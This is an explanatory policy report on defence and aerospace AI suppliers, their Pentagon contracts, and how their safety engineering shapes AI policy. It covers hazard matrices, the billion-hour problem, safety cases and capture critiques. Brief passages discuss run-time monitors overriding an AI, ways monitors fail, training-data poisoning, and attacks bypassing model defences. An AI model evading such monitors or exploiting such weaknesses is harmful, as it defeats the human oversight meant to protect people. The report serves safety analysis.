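# Military and aerospace AI vendors and their role in shaping AI safety policy

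## Who the suppliers are and where they meet AI safety policy

Armed forces and aircraft makers buy much of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Those companies also help make the rules for AI, through staff who advise government agencies, draft technical standards, build tests and lobby legislators. AI safety policy consists of the laws, standards, test procedures and purchasing rules that governments use to try to keep AI systems from doing unacceptable harm. Some of it was made for weapons, some for civil aircraft and some for the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and a single company can now be subject to all three.

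Supporters of the suppliers' role in AI safety policy argue that suppliers employ the engineers who know best how these systems fail. Critics reply that suppliers have an interest in tests their products can pass. Most of the contracts and disputes are American, so the American companies and agencies need the most introduction.

### Three groups of supplier

Prime contractors are the large, traditional defence manufacturers that hold contracts directly with the government and pass parts of the work to smaller firms. The five biggest in the United States are Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Northrop Grumman, General Dynamics and Boeing. Their AI is usually part of a larger system, such as an aircraft's sensors or a missile-defence network. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) analyses federal procurement data and puts Lockheed Martin's defence revenue at $76 billion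 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and RTX's at $35 billion. It was written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University that wants tighter controls on military AI. The revenue figures cover jets, missiles and everything else the two companies sold. The AI share is hard to establish because some of the spending is secret and AI is spread across programmes that the budget lists under other names.

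Defence technology firms are newer companies that specialise in military software or autonomous machines. Palantir, founded in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks, sells software that merges an armed force's data and helps it choose targets. Anduril, founded in 2017, began with surveillance towers on the Mexican border and now makes drones and munitions that run on its own software, Lattice. Toh and Ayoub put fiscal 2025 defence revenue at $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir. The two firms' combined defence revenue is about 2.4 per cent of Lockheed Martin's.

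Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defence revenue grew by 143 per cent in a typical year and Palantir's by 54 per cent, the fastest and fifth-fastest rates among the hundred largest defence contractors. These rates are high partly because the companies started from a small base (Anduril had $27 million of defence revenue in 2019). But in 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and by February 2026 Palantir's market value was higher than that of all but one of the five biggest prime contractors. Smaller firms in the group include Shield AI, whose software flies drones, and Scale AI, which labels training data for AI developers and builds tests for finished models.

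Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all signed contracts in 2025 with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the administration has called the Department of War since September of that year. These companies came late to the military market. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped a similar ban the year after, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). They largely offer the armed forces the same models they sell to everyone else, sometimes in adapted versions. A developer's choices about what its model will refuse to do therefore tend to carry over into military use, unless somebody changes them.

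The groups also build on one another's products. The military has used Anthropic's model, Claude, through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. Shield AI relies on Palantir for key components. Applied Intuition, a self-driving software company, leads one of the winning teams in a Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms. The team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for machines. When products are combined like this, it is not obvious whose safety rules apply, since the company that trained the model may never deal with the military unit that uses it.

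SpaceX is both a defence supplier and a frontier AI developer. It makes rockets and satellites, and its satellite contracts put it among the forty largest government contractors by 2025 defence revenue, where it is the youngest company. It became a frontier developer by taking over xAI, which trains the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, gives February 2, 2026 as the takeover's effective date. People familiar with the deal said it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Verdict reported that xAI investors were to get 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each share they held.

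Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI before the merger, and the prospectus projected that he would hold about 82 per cent of the votes after the share sale. The same management therefore deals with the aviation regulator over rocket launches, the Pentagon over Starshield (a secure satellite network for government customers), and the government's model testers over Grok. NASA, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were already SpaceX customers, and KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* noted that they had some authority to review the merger.

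### The 2025 and 2026 contracts

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's award had already become public in June. The companies were to build prototypes of AI agents, software that carries out a string of tasks with little supervision, for combat, intelligence and office work. The Pentagon committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at the time of its award (Breaking Defense, 2025).

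Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement", and GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* used the same term for OpenAI's. An other transaction agreement is a contract exempt from most federal purchasing rules. Congress allowed these agreements for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies unwilling to do the ordinary paperwork. The two sides negotiate many terms that the rules would otherwise fix, such as who owns the data and what the government may inspect. If the agency held a competition for the first award and the prototype succeeds, the agency can award a production contract without holding another.

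Experimental and research contracts are attractive because they are fast, but some may not require test and evaluation (the military's formal process for finding out whether a system works and is safe) or even a risk assessment. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, warns about this and considers such checks essential for projects that address critical national security problems.

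The text of the 2025 agreements was not public until The Intercept sued for it and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Besides selling software, all four companies agreed to help inform the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, comment on its plans for adopting the technology and join it in tabletop exercises, which are simulations of real situations. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI". The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of future models, on the reasoning that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and can help the Pentagon avoid surprises.

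A supplier under such a contract advises its customer on the dangers of its own product. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, and that the developers' risk forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have focused on dangers that serve the companies' interests, such as an arms race. The agreements show that the advisory role exists and that the Pentagon asked for it, but not what advice the companies gave or whether officials acted on it.

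On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced a second round of agreements, with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Oracle was added to the initial list of seven later that day, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The official release calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", a loose use of the term, since Nvidia is best known for chips and Oracle for databases and cloud computing. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. By September, officials were preparing to move all classified work off its models, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

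The agreements cover the two security levels the Pentagon uses for classified data on cloud systems, the higher of which handles top-secret material. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* found it unclear whether every company had clearance to operate at those levels on the day of the announcement. It also quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Very little else is public. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the department had given "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics". The phrase "lawful operational use" still matters because it points to the law as the limit on use and does not mention the supplier's usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its AI.

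### Two meanings of "safety"

A weapons engineer and an AI researcher can both say that they work on safety and mean quite different things.

System safety is the engineering discipline of finding the ways a system can cause harm and showing that each is acceptably unlikely. The aerospace and weapons industries have practised it for decades. Engineers list the hazards, rate each by how bad it would be and how often it might happen, and redesign the system to reduce the worst. A named official must then accept the remaining risk. For example, if an enemy can jam a drone's radio link, engineers want to know whether the drone will circle, land, fly home or continue an attack when it loses the link, and they want evidence that it will do so every time. According to Toh and Ayoub, autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, and fairly basic jamming defeated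 them.

Frontier AI safety is work on the dangers of highly capable general models, chiefly misuse, unintended behaviour and loss of human control. The person misusing a model may be anyone with a laptop. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, which it developed with the government's civilian centre for testing AI models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the aim as measuring how much a model adds to what a novice could do alone. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases, which is more worrying for the people who design safeguards.

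System safety and AI safety differ partly in scope. System safety deals with a particular machine in a stated use, so an engineer can at least try to list what might go wrong. A general model has no fixed use, and its developer cannot know who will use it or what they will ask. Skill in one field also does not guarantee skill in the other. A company that has done hazard analysis for fifty years may know little about whether a language model will deceive its operator, and a frontier developer may never have had to show that a weapon's guidance will fail safely.

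Frontier AI safety and military reliability can conflict. A model's refusal to discuss nerve agents, for example, is a safeguard in frontier AI safety but a fault to a military chemist planning a defence against those agents. Two documents in The Intercept's collection indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its model's refusals to a minimum. Both the Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. Whatever the final contract contained, the drafts show how a military user's reasonable demand for reliability can become a demand to loosen a safeguard.

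Khlaaf describes independent assessment of suppliers' claims as "an existing core requirement of military and safety-critical systems", but American law has no general requirement for an outside body to approve a frontier model before its release.

### Where suppliers and policy meet

Suppliers come into contact with AI safety policy in six main ways.

1. Seats on safety bodies: employees of suppliers join the boards and consortia from which agencies take advice on AI risk.
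2. Standards committees: suppliers' engineers write much of the text of consensus standards, which a regulator may then accept as a way to meet its rules.
3. Testing: suppliers test their own products, give government testers access and data, and sometimes build the tests that officials use.
4. Contract terms: a supplier and an agency settle between them what the agency may do with the AI, who may inspect it and who sees the results.
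5. Research funding: the Pentagon pays companies and universities to study how to make AI reliable, and suppliers finance outside researchers too.
6. Lobbying: companies pay lobbyists, and their executives give to political committees, to press for or against bills on AI, testing and purchasing.

Across all of these, people move between companies and government. Toh and Ayoub give the example of Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril who became undersecretary of the Army in September 2025. He is responsible for the Army's acquisition strategy and promised to stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances. Earlier that year, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, as lieutenant colonels to help guide the Army's AI strategy. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies.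 That rule addresses the most direct conflict of interest, but advice on strategy can still raise demand for the type of product a company sells.

### Who does what in government

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, produces measurements, standards and voluntary guidance. It houses the civilian centre for testing frontier models, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on AI's commercial potential, while keeping its work on vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The name changed again after President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according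 to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The centre is now officially CAISSI, but CAISI was its name during most of the events covered here and is still clearer.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI can't license a model or keep one off the market. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and found that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently begun supervising the center informally. Critics fear political interference with its findings, while others think the connection could bring it more money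 and standing.

A body that size has good reason to accept help from companies. The government picked chemistry as DualChem's subject, according to Scale, but Scale did much of the building, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could readily make more tests like it for any field the government cares about. Scale also supplies the Pentagon. The Army has spent more than $100 million on its data-labelling services since 2021. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.

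The CDAO buys AI for the Pentagon, and its stated mission is to "accelerate DoD adoption of data, analytics, and AI". It used its own purchasing authority for the July 2025 awards. Testing is largely the job of other offices. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to report candidly on weapons they wanted to buy. The services' own test agencies run the trials, under conditions meant to resemble combat. The director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Toh and Ayoub say that the Pentagon has since "sharply curtailed" its department-wide testing of major weapons.

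The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. Under the 2023 text, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It requires these weapons to be tested realistically and designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban them or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Since the directive is an internal policy, a Secretary of Defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

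In civil aviation, by contrast, an aircraft maker needs a regulator's approval before it can sell at all. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies civil aircraft in the United States, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in the EU, and the Civil Aviation Authority in Britain. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets the minimum standards that national authorities implement. Military aircraft mostly fall outside this system, and the armed services judge the airworthiness of their own aircraft. But many manufacturers supply both markets, and their engineers sit on the committees that write the software standards civil regulators accept. Those standards assume that an engineer can trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. A neural network's behaviour is learned from data and can't be traced in this way, so regulators and manufacturers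 are now working out together what should count as proof instead.

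## The case for using suppliers' safety engineering

The best argument for giving aerospace and defence firms a part in AI safety policy is that they already have to show that a machine is acceptably safe before anyone uses it, a requirement most AI developers do not face. Regulators and military customers put the burden of proof on the manufacturer because a jet engine or a missile can kill people when it fails. The industry has spent decades developing methods to meet this requirement, and supporters think AI policy should draw on those methods and the people who know how to use them.

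### What the companies offer

GE Aerospace makes the most direct case for using suppliers' safety engineering. In September 2024 the engine maker joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of about 280 organisations that NIST set up to help write guidelines for AI. According to *Squad Goals* (Noon, 2024), an article on the company's website, an aircraft with an engine from GE Aerospace or one of its partners takes off every two seconds. "There really is no room for error," Paul Ardis, the company's AI technology manager, told Noon.

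GE Aerospace also gave NIST more specific advice in comments filed in January 2024, arguing that developers should prove an AI system on real data before testing it on synthetic (computer-generated) examples. Its example was a system that inspects manufactured parts. A developer with few photographs of real defects may generate artificial ones, and a system that does well on those could still miss a real crack. The company wanted a human expert to check all synthetic data before use, and it urged NIST to encourage the same practice in other industries where bad data could affect safety.

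Northrop Grumman (2022) commented on a draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The draft described accuracy as how well a model captures relationships in its training data. The company pointed out that this assumes the data are correct, when they may be biased. Five months later Muller (2022), who led its work on responsible technology, wrote that the next draft had addressed the company's earlier comments. People who build such systems tend to notice the need for modest corrections like these.

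Some suppliers that joined the consortium have a different background. GDIT (2024), the information technology arm of General Dynamics, pointed to two decades of supporting AI across the government and offered to help assess large language models. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, offered knowledge of national security and of attacks on machine learning. Putting AI into government offices is useful experience, but it differs from having to prove that an engine won't fail. The companies with the longest record of such proof have not always taken part. When NIST asked for comments on its work under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, GE Aerospace and Palantir replied, but RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics are not on its published list of respondents.

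Suppliers also mix safety advice with commercial requests. In 2025 the Aerospace Industries Association, the American industry's trade body, sent the White House its *AIA Recommendations on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. It called for test ranges and independent checks on AI in defence systems, but also wanted the government to move from "AI Can't Be Trusted" to "AI Must Be Used". Palantir (2025) told the same consultation that agencies need their own skilled test teams to act as counterparts to vendors, in a letter that is largely about buying AI faster. The case for involving suppliers rests mostly on their engineering, and their interest in sales does not make that engineering wrong.

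### Rating the hazards

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out a common method that American military programmes use to find, classify and reduce hazards. RTX's *Safety and quality* page lists the same family of standards among those the company applies throughout a product's life. Gill's Booz Allen presentation, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), divides the process into eight steps, which begin with a written plan and continue for as long as the system is in service.

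For a drone whose radio link an enemy can jam, one hazard is that it drifts over a town and crashes. Engineers rate the severity and probability of that hazard on fixed scales. A catastrophic hazard is one that could kill someone or cause a very large loss, and a frequent one is likely to happen often in the life of the system. Combining the two ratings gives a risk level. This is the matrix as conference slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduce it:

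| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

If the crash could kill someone and will probably happen at some point in the drone's life, it is rated catastrophic and occasional, so the risk is High. A second radio and an automatic return home might reduce the likelihood to remote, which lowers the risk to Serious. Further work might make the crash improbable, which lowers the risk to Medium. A potentially fatal hazard stays at Medium or above unless the designers eliminate it.

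The standard also ranks the remedies. Removing the hazard is best, followed by changing the design, adding safety devices and adding warnings. Training and written procedures come last, because they depend on people following them. By that ranking, a chatbot's notice that it can make mistakes is one of the weakest protections. Engineers then check that the remedies work, and an official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. A programme manager can accept a Medium risk, but a High one goes to the service's top acquisition official.

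Software is hard to place on the probability scale. Engineers can measure how fast a metal part wears out, but a software fault is present from the start and has no effect until a particular input triggers it. MIL-STD-882E therefore has engineers rate software by how much control it has over a hazard. Code that can act with no chance for a person or another system to intervene gets the most demanding analysis and testing. This part of the method suits AI fairly well, since an engineer can assess how much authority a model has without knowing how often it will be wrong.

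### The billion-hour problem

Civil aviation sets a numerical limit for each class of serious failure. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, has engineers estimate the average probability of these failures per flight hour. A "major" failure condition, which makes the crew's job noticeably harder, should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition and once in a billion for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many of those on board. No single fault may be enough to cause a catastrophic condition.

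According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the one-in-a-billion target comes from a goal of less than one accident from all system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours. The figure of 100 is an assumed round number. The target applies to each failure condition separately, so it doesn't mean that an aircraft will crash only once in a billion hours.

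Nobody could show through flight testing alone that a design meets this target. Suppose catastrophic failures happen at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of flying T hours without one is then e^(−rT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than r, a tester needs enough failure-free hours that a system failing at rate r would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing them. Setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT ≈ 3, so if r is one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours.

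A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to log the required 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or nearly 1,600 years. If the design changed significantly, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Less strict targets can be tested directly. By the same calculation, showing a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in a year. Engineers combine components tested this way to reach failure rates that they could never test directly. If each of two flight computers fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which is ten times better than the target of one in a billion.

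The case for redundancy depends on components failing independently. Two computers on the same power supply can fail together, and two running the same faulty program probably will. Engineers have to search the design for such shared causes, and no number of flight hours can replace that search. This is a serious problem for AI, because two copies of a neural network make the same mistakes on the same inputs, and separately trained networks may share blind spots if they learned from similar data.

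Rebellion Defense, a defence software firm, argued in comments to NIST on its AI guidance that engineers decide which behaviours to allow, then build the system to leave as little undefined behaviour as possible. It contrasted this with running a system many times to find out how it tends to behave. Rebellion overstates the contrast, since aircraft makers also test a great deal, but it is right that testing confirms a design argument and can't replace one.

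### Assurance levels and safety cases

For airborne software, the design argument is largely about how people developed it. DO-178C, the main civil standard, sets five design assurance levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the decision's result on its own, and someone other than the author must check much of the work. Nobody calculates a failure rate for the program. The required effort increases with the harm the software could do, and the records let an outsider check that the company did the work.

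The Aerospace Industries Association wants similar levels for AI in government. More critical tasks would have stricter requirements for choosing data and models, and closer review. Similarly, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, calls for confidence in an AI system to match the risk if it fails (MAA, 2025). Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the guidance suggests that performing at least as well as what it replaces may be enough.

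The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* opposes any higher safety requirement for AI than for conventional systems with the same risk. This is reasonable as a standard for outcomes, since a passenger has no reason to care which kind of software caused a crash. But it does not justify requiring only the same paperwork, because engineers may need more evidence to be equally confident in a technology they understand less well.

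A safety case brings all this evidence together in a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For the drone, the top claim might be that it will not injure anyone on the ground if it loses its link over a particular training range. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the drone detects the loss within two seconds and that it then flies home without outside help. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or an analysis of shared failures. The case also has to state its assumptions, perhaps that no one is also jamming satellite navigation. A reviewer can then challenge a particular claim or assumption, which is much harder to do when a company only gives a general assurance that it tested thoroughly.

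### Systems without a specified function

The main objection is that these methods all start from a description of what the system is for, and a general-purpose model has no such description. The same model might summarise a memo and help choose a target, so no single severity rating applies to it.

The probability rating is no easier to assign. The billion-hour calculation treats failures as random events that occur at a steady rate, but someone attacking a model keeps trying until it fails, and may then be able to repeat the attack at will. Engineers can learn little about this risk from a long record of trouble-free use.

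Aerospace engineers know about part of this problem. In slides for Collins Aerospace, an RTX business, Cofer (2023) described several ways a learned system can surprise its designers. It may respond badly to an input that falls between its training examples, make a large error after a small disturbance, or become unreliable near the edge of its "operational design domain", the range of conditions its designers specified. Engineers can look for all of these failures in an aircraft's vision system, which has a specified domain, but they can't test the edge of the domain for a chatbot that is open to any question.

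Engineers have proposed about 60 extra tasks for developing AI functions safely. But the Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's trade body, conceded to the White House that these methods do not scale up to real problems, especially for deep neural networks such as large language models. Yet its aviation principles describe current certification as largely suitable for AI that stops learning before it enters service. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a deep neural network can stop learning before it enters service and still be too large for the proposed methods. Aviation bodies are now writing standards for machine-learned components, but MAA (2024) acknowledged that the specific standards needed to certify them were still lacking.

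Supporters of the engineering approach reply that engineers can narrow the conditions of use and stop relying on the model alone. Palantir argued for narrow uses well before chatbots became popular. Its response to a NIST plan, *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (Bowman and Mukherjee, 2019), maintained that safety assessments have to be specific to a field and an application, and recommended fresh tests whenever someone reuses an AI system's outputs for a new task. On this view, engineers need to show only that a language model is safe enough for a specific use, such as sorting maintenance reports with a mechanic checking the results, rather than safe in general.

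The other half of the reply is a run-time monitor, a small, separate program that checks the AI's behavior while it operates and can override it. An AI pilot might fly the drone most of the time while the monitor tracks a few measurable things, such as height, speed and distance from a forbidden area. When the drone is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a simple backup program that levels the wings and flies home. Engineers can't verify the AI pilot to the highest level, but they may be able to verify the monitor and the backup, which are short and have exact specifications. F-16 fighters have a similar system for human pilots that automatically takes the controls to avoid a crash into the ground.

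If the AI gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in a million, a dangerous command gets through about once in a billion hours. But this again assumes that the two programs fail independently, which they would not if a broken height sensor misled both. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A drone can usually turn for home, but a ship's defence system that holds its fire against an incoming missile may lose the ship.

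Software companies have reached much the same idea without an aerospace background. More than 80 organisations answered a NIST request about the security of AI agents in March 2026. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that several of them, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued for at least one fixed layer of enforcement outside the model. Other respondents cited attacks that got past models' own defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Booz Allen was among those that recommended giving agents only the access they need and running them in isolation. This agreement is good evidence that the method carries over to general-purpose AI, but weaker evidence that defence suppliers have to be the ones to introduce it, since others proposed it too.

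Monitors work best on actions that a simple rule can check. A program can reliably stop an agent from deleting a file or spending more than $100, but it can't reliably tell whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner, because that depends on what the answer means and who is asking. Developers often use a second AI model to filter such answers, but they then need evidence that the filter works.

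Keeping a model's use narrow is also hard when a customer wants it for its breadth. The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements put general-purpose models on classified networks for "lawful operational use", which covers a wide range of tasks. A safety case for one task would not apply to another without a new hazard assessment.

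## The case that suppliers weaken the rules they help to write

Critics of the suppliers' influence mostly agree that hazard analysis and safety cases work. They object that AI companies have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering without its requirements, and that armed forces are accepting the weaker version. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) set out this view in detail in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry's power. They mainly criticise frontier developers and organisations that work on frontier AI safety, and what they want to protect is largely the methods that prime contractors have long had to follow.

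### Who decides what is safe enough

Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, developed some of the first formal methods for analysing the risks of a new technology. He had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power. Engineers can estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, but whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the public values, so Starr wanted society's decision-makers to settle the second question. He saw signs of autocracy in a country where technical experts settled both questions.

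Deciding how much risk is acceptable sets a risk threshold, the level of exposure above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He wanted designers to aim far lower, at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that American thresholds for dangerous technologies largely came from public deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI, so companies have set their own. The two argue that this leaves technologists to decide how many deaths are acceptable when AI is used by the military.

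Starr complicates the argument a little, because he came from the nuclear industry and still proposed a numerical limit that outsiders could check. The critics can reply that he only proposed the limit and that public bodies had to decide. But his example suggests that an industry's experts can help draft a threshold without weakening it.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West use "safety revisionism" to mean replacing established safety methods with looser ones under the same names. Their first example is the word "safety", which AI developers often use to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities. A targeting system could follow its operator's intentions and still be unsafe because it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

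The meaning of "safety case" has changed in a similar way. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, refers to a target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West consider this backwards, because society should set the target first and the safety case should then show whether the system meets it. They contrast developers' claims with the grades that engineers use for protective equipment, such as an emergency shut-off. The lowest grade allows the equipment to fail between 1 and 10 per cent of the times it is needed, and the highest allows at most 0.01 per cent. A developer's claim that its model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" includes no such number and leaves "catastrophe" undefined.

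In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. AI developers use the term to mean probing a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards. This can find real faults, but it can't show how the model will perform in a particular military task. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with aviation, where a regulator approves a specific aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

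The practical danger is that the official who must accept a system's remaining risk sees familiar terms and assumes they are backed by the usual evidence. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it identifies a specific way a change of vocabulary could lead to a bad decision. However, Khlaaf and Myers West do not name an official who made this mistake.

### How an arms race lowers the threshold

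The arms-race argument starts from the claim that the country that adopts AI fastest will have the stronger armed forces. If China is close behind, any delay puts the United States at risk, and safety work causes delay. To someone who accepts this, almost any possible accident looks tolerable compared with a possible defeat in war. Khlaaf and Myers West find versions of this reasoning among AI executives and politicians. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said in February 2025 that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They respond that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

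They also point out that American engineers devised the nuclear thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union. That competition did not force the country to give up limits on risk, so competition needn't do so now. This historical argument is good, but they are less convincing when they doubt that AI can give much of a military advantage, because general models have become far more capable since April 2025, when they wrote. Still, a more capable model needs a threshold too, and perhaps a stricter one if commanders rely on it more.

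Khlaaf and Myers West think that lower thresholds would damage national security itself. Attackers can plant false material in the web pages that models learn from. Commercial and military versions of a model are often closely related, so an enemy may find weaknesses in one by studying the other. As the Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

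Errors can also build up when one AI system's output feeds another. Khlaaf and Myers West cite press reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, although such models perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation could affect the choice of a target. Another Israeli program reportedly estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile-phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. These reports show what can happen when an army relies on poorly tested systems, but not that a supplier persuaded anyone to change a rule.

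Weaker military rules could also affect civilian life, because military and civilian safety standards influence each other. If an army accepts less evidence that an AI system is safe, police forces and energy companies may come to accept less as well.

### From selling to policymaking

Toh and Ayoub worry more about institutions than vocabulary. They argue that industry leaders have gained a larger role in making policy on how the military buys, tests and oversees technology from which they profit. They mention the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which made more than 100 recommendations that became law in 2021.

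Toh and Ayoub argue that the companies' influence goes well beyond political spending. Suppliers present AI as the difference between winning and losing a war, and themselves as the only ones who can provide it. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has blamed excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's loss of deterrence against China. Toh and Ayoub think this framing has encouraged shortcuts in purchasing and testing.

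The financial interest and the access are plain, but it is harder to say whether they harmed the public. Both parties in Congress supported the commission's recommendations, and a recommendation can benefit a technology company and still be a good idea.

### A test for regulatory capture

These critics fear what is usually called regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, often to keep out competitors. He later advised researchers to infer a rule's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) reply in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that this method makes capture far too easy to find, since almost any rule benefits somebody.

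They define capture as regulation moving repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own "intent and action". Anyone who alleges it should do three things:

1. State what the public interest is, in a form that others can challenge and show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

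Showing that a company had a motive to weaken a rule, or benefited from a weak one, does not prove that the company weakened it. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad regulator, because he expected the regulator to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

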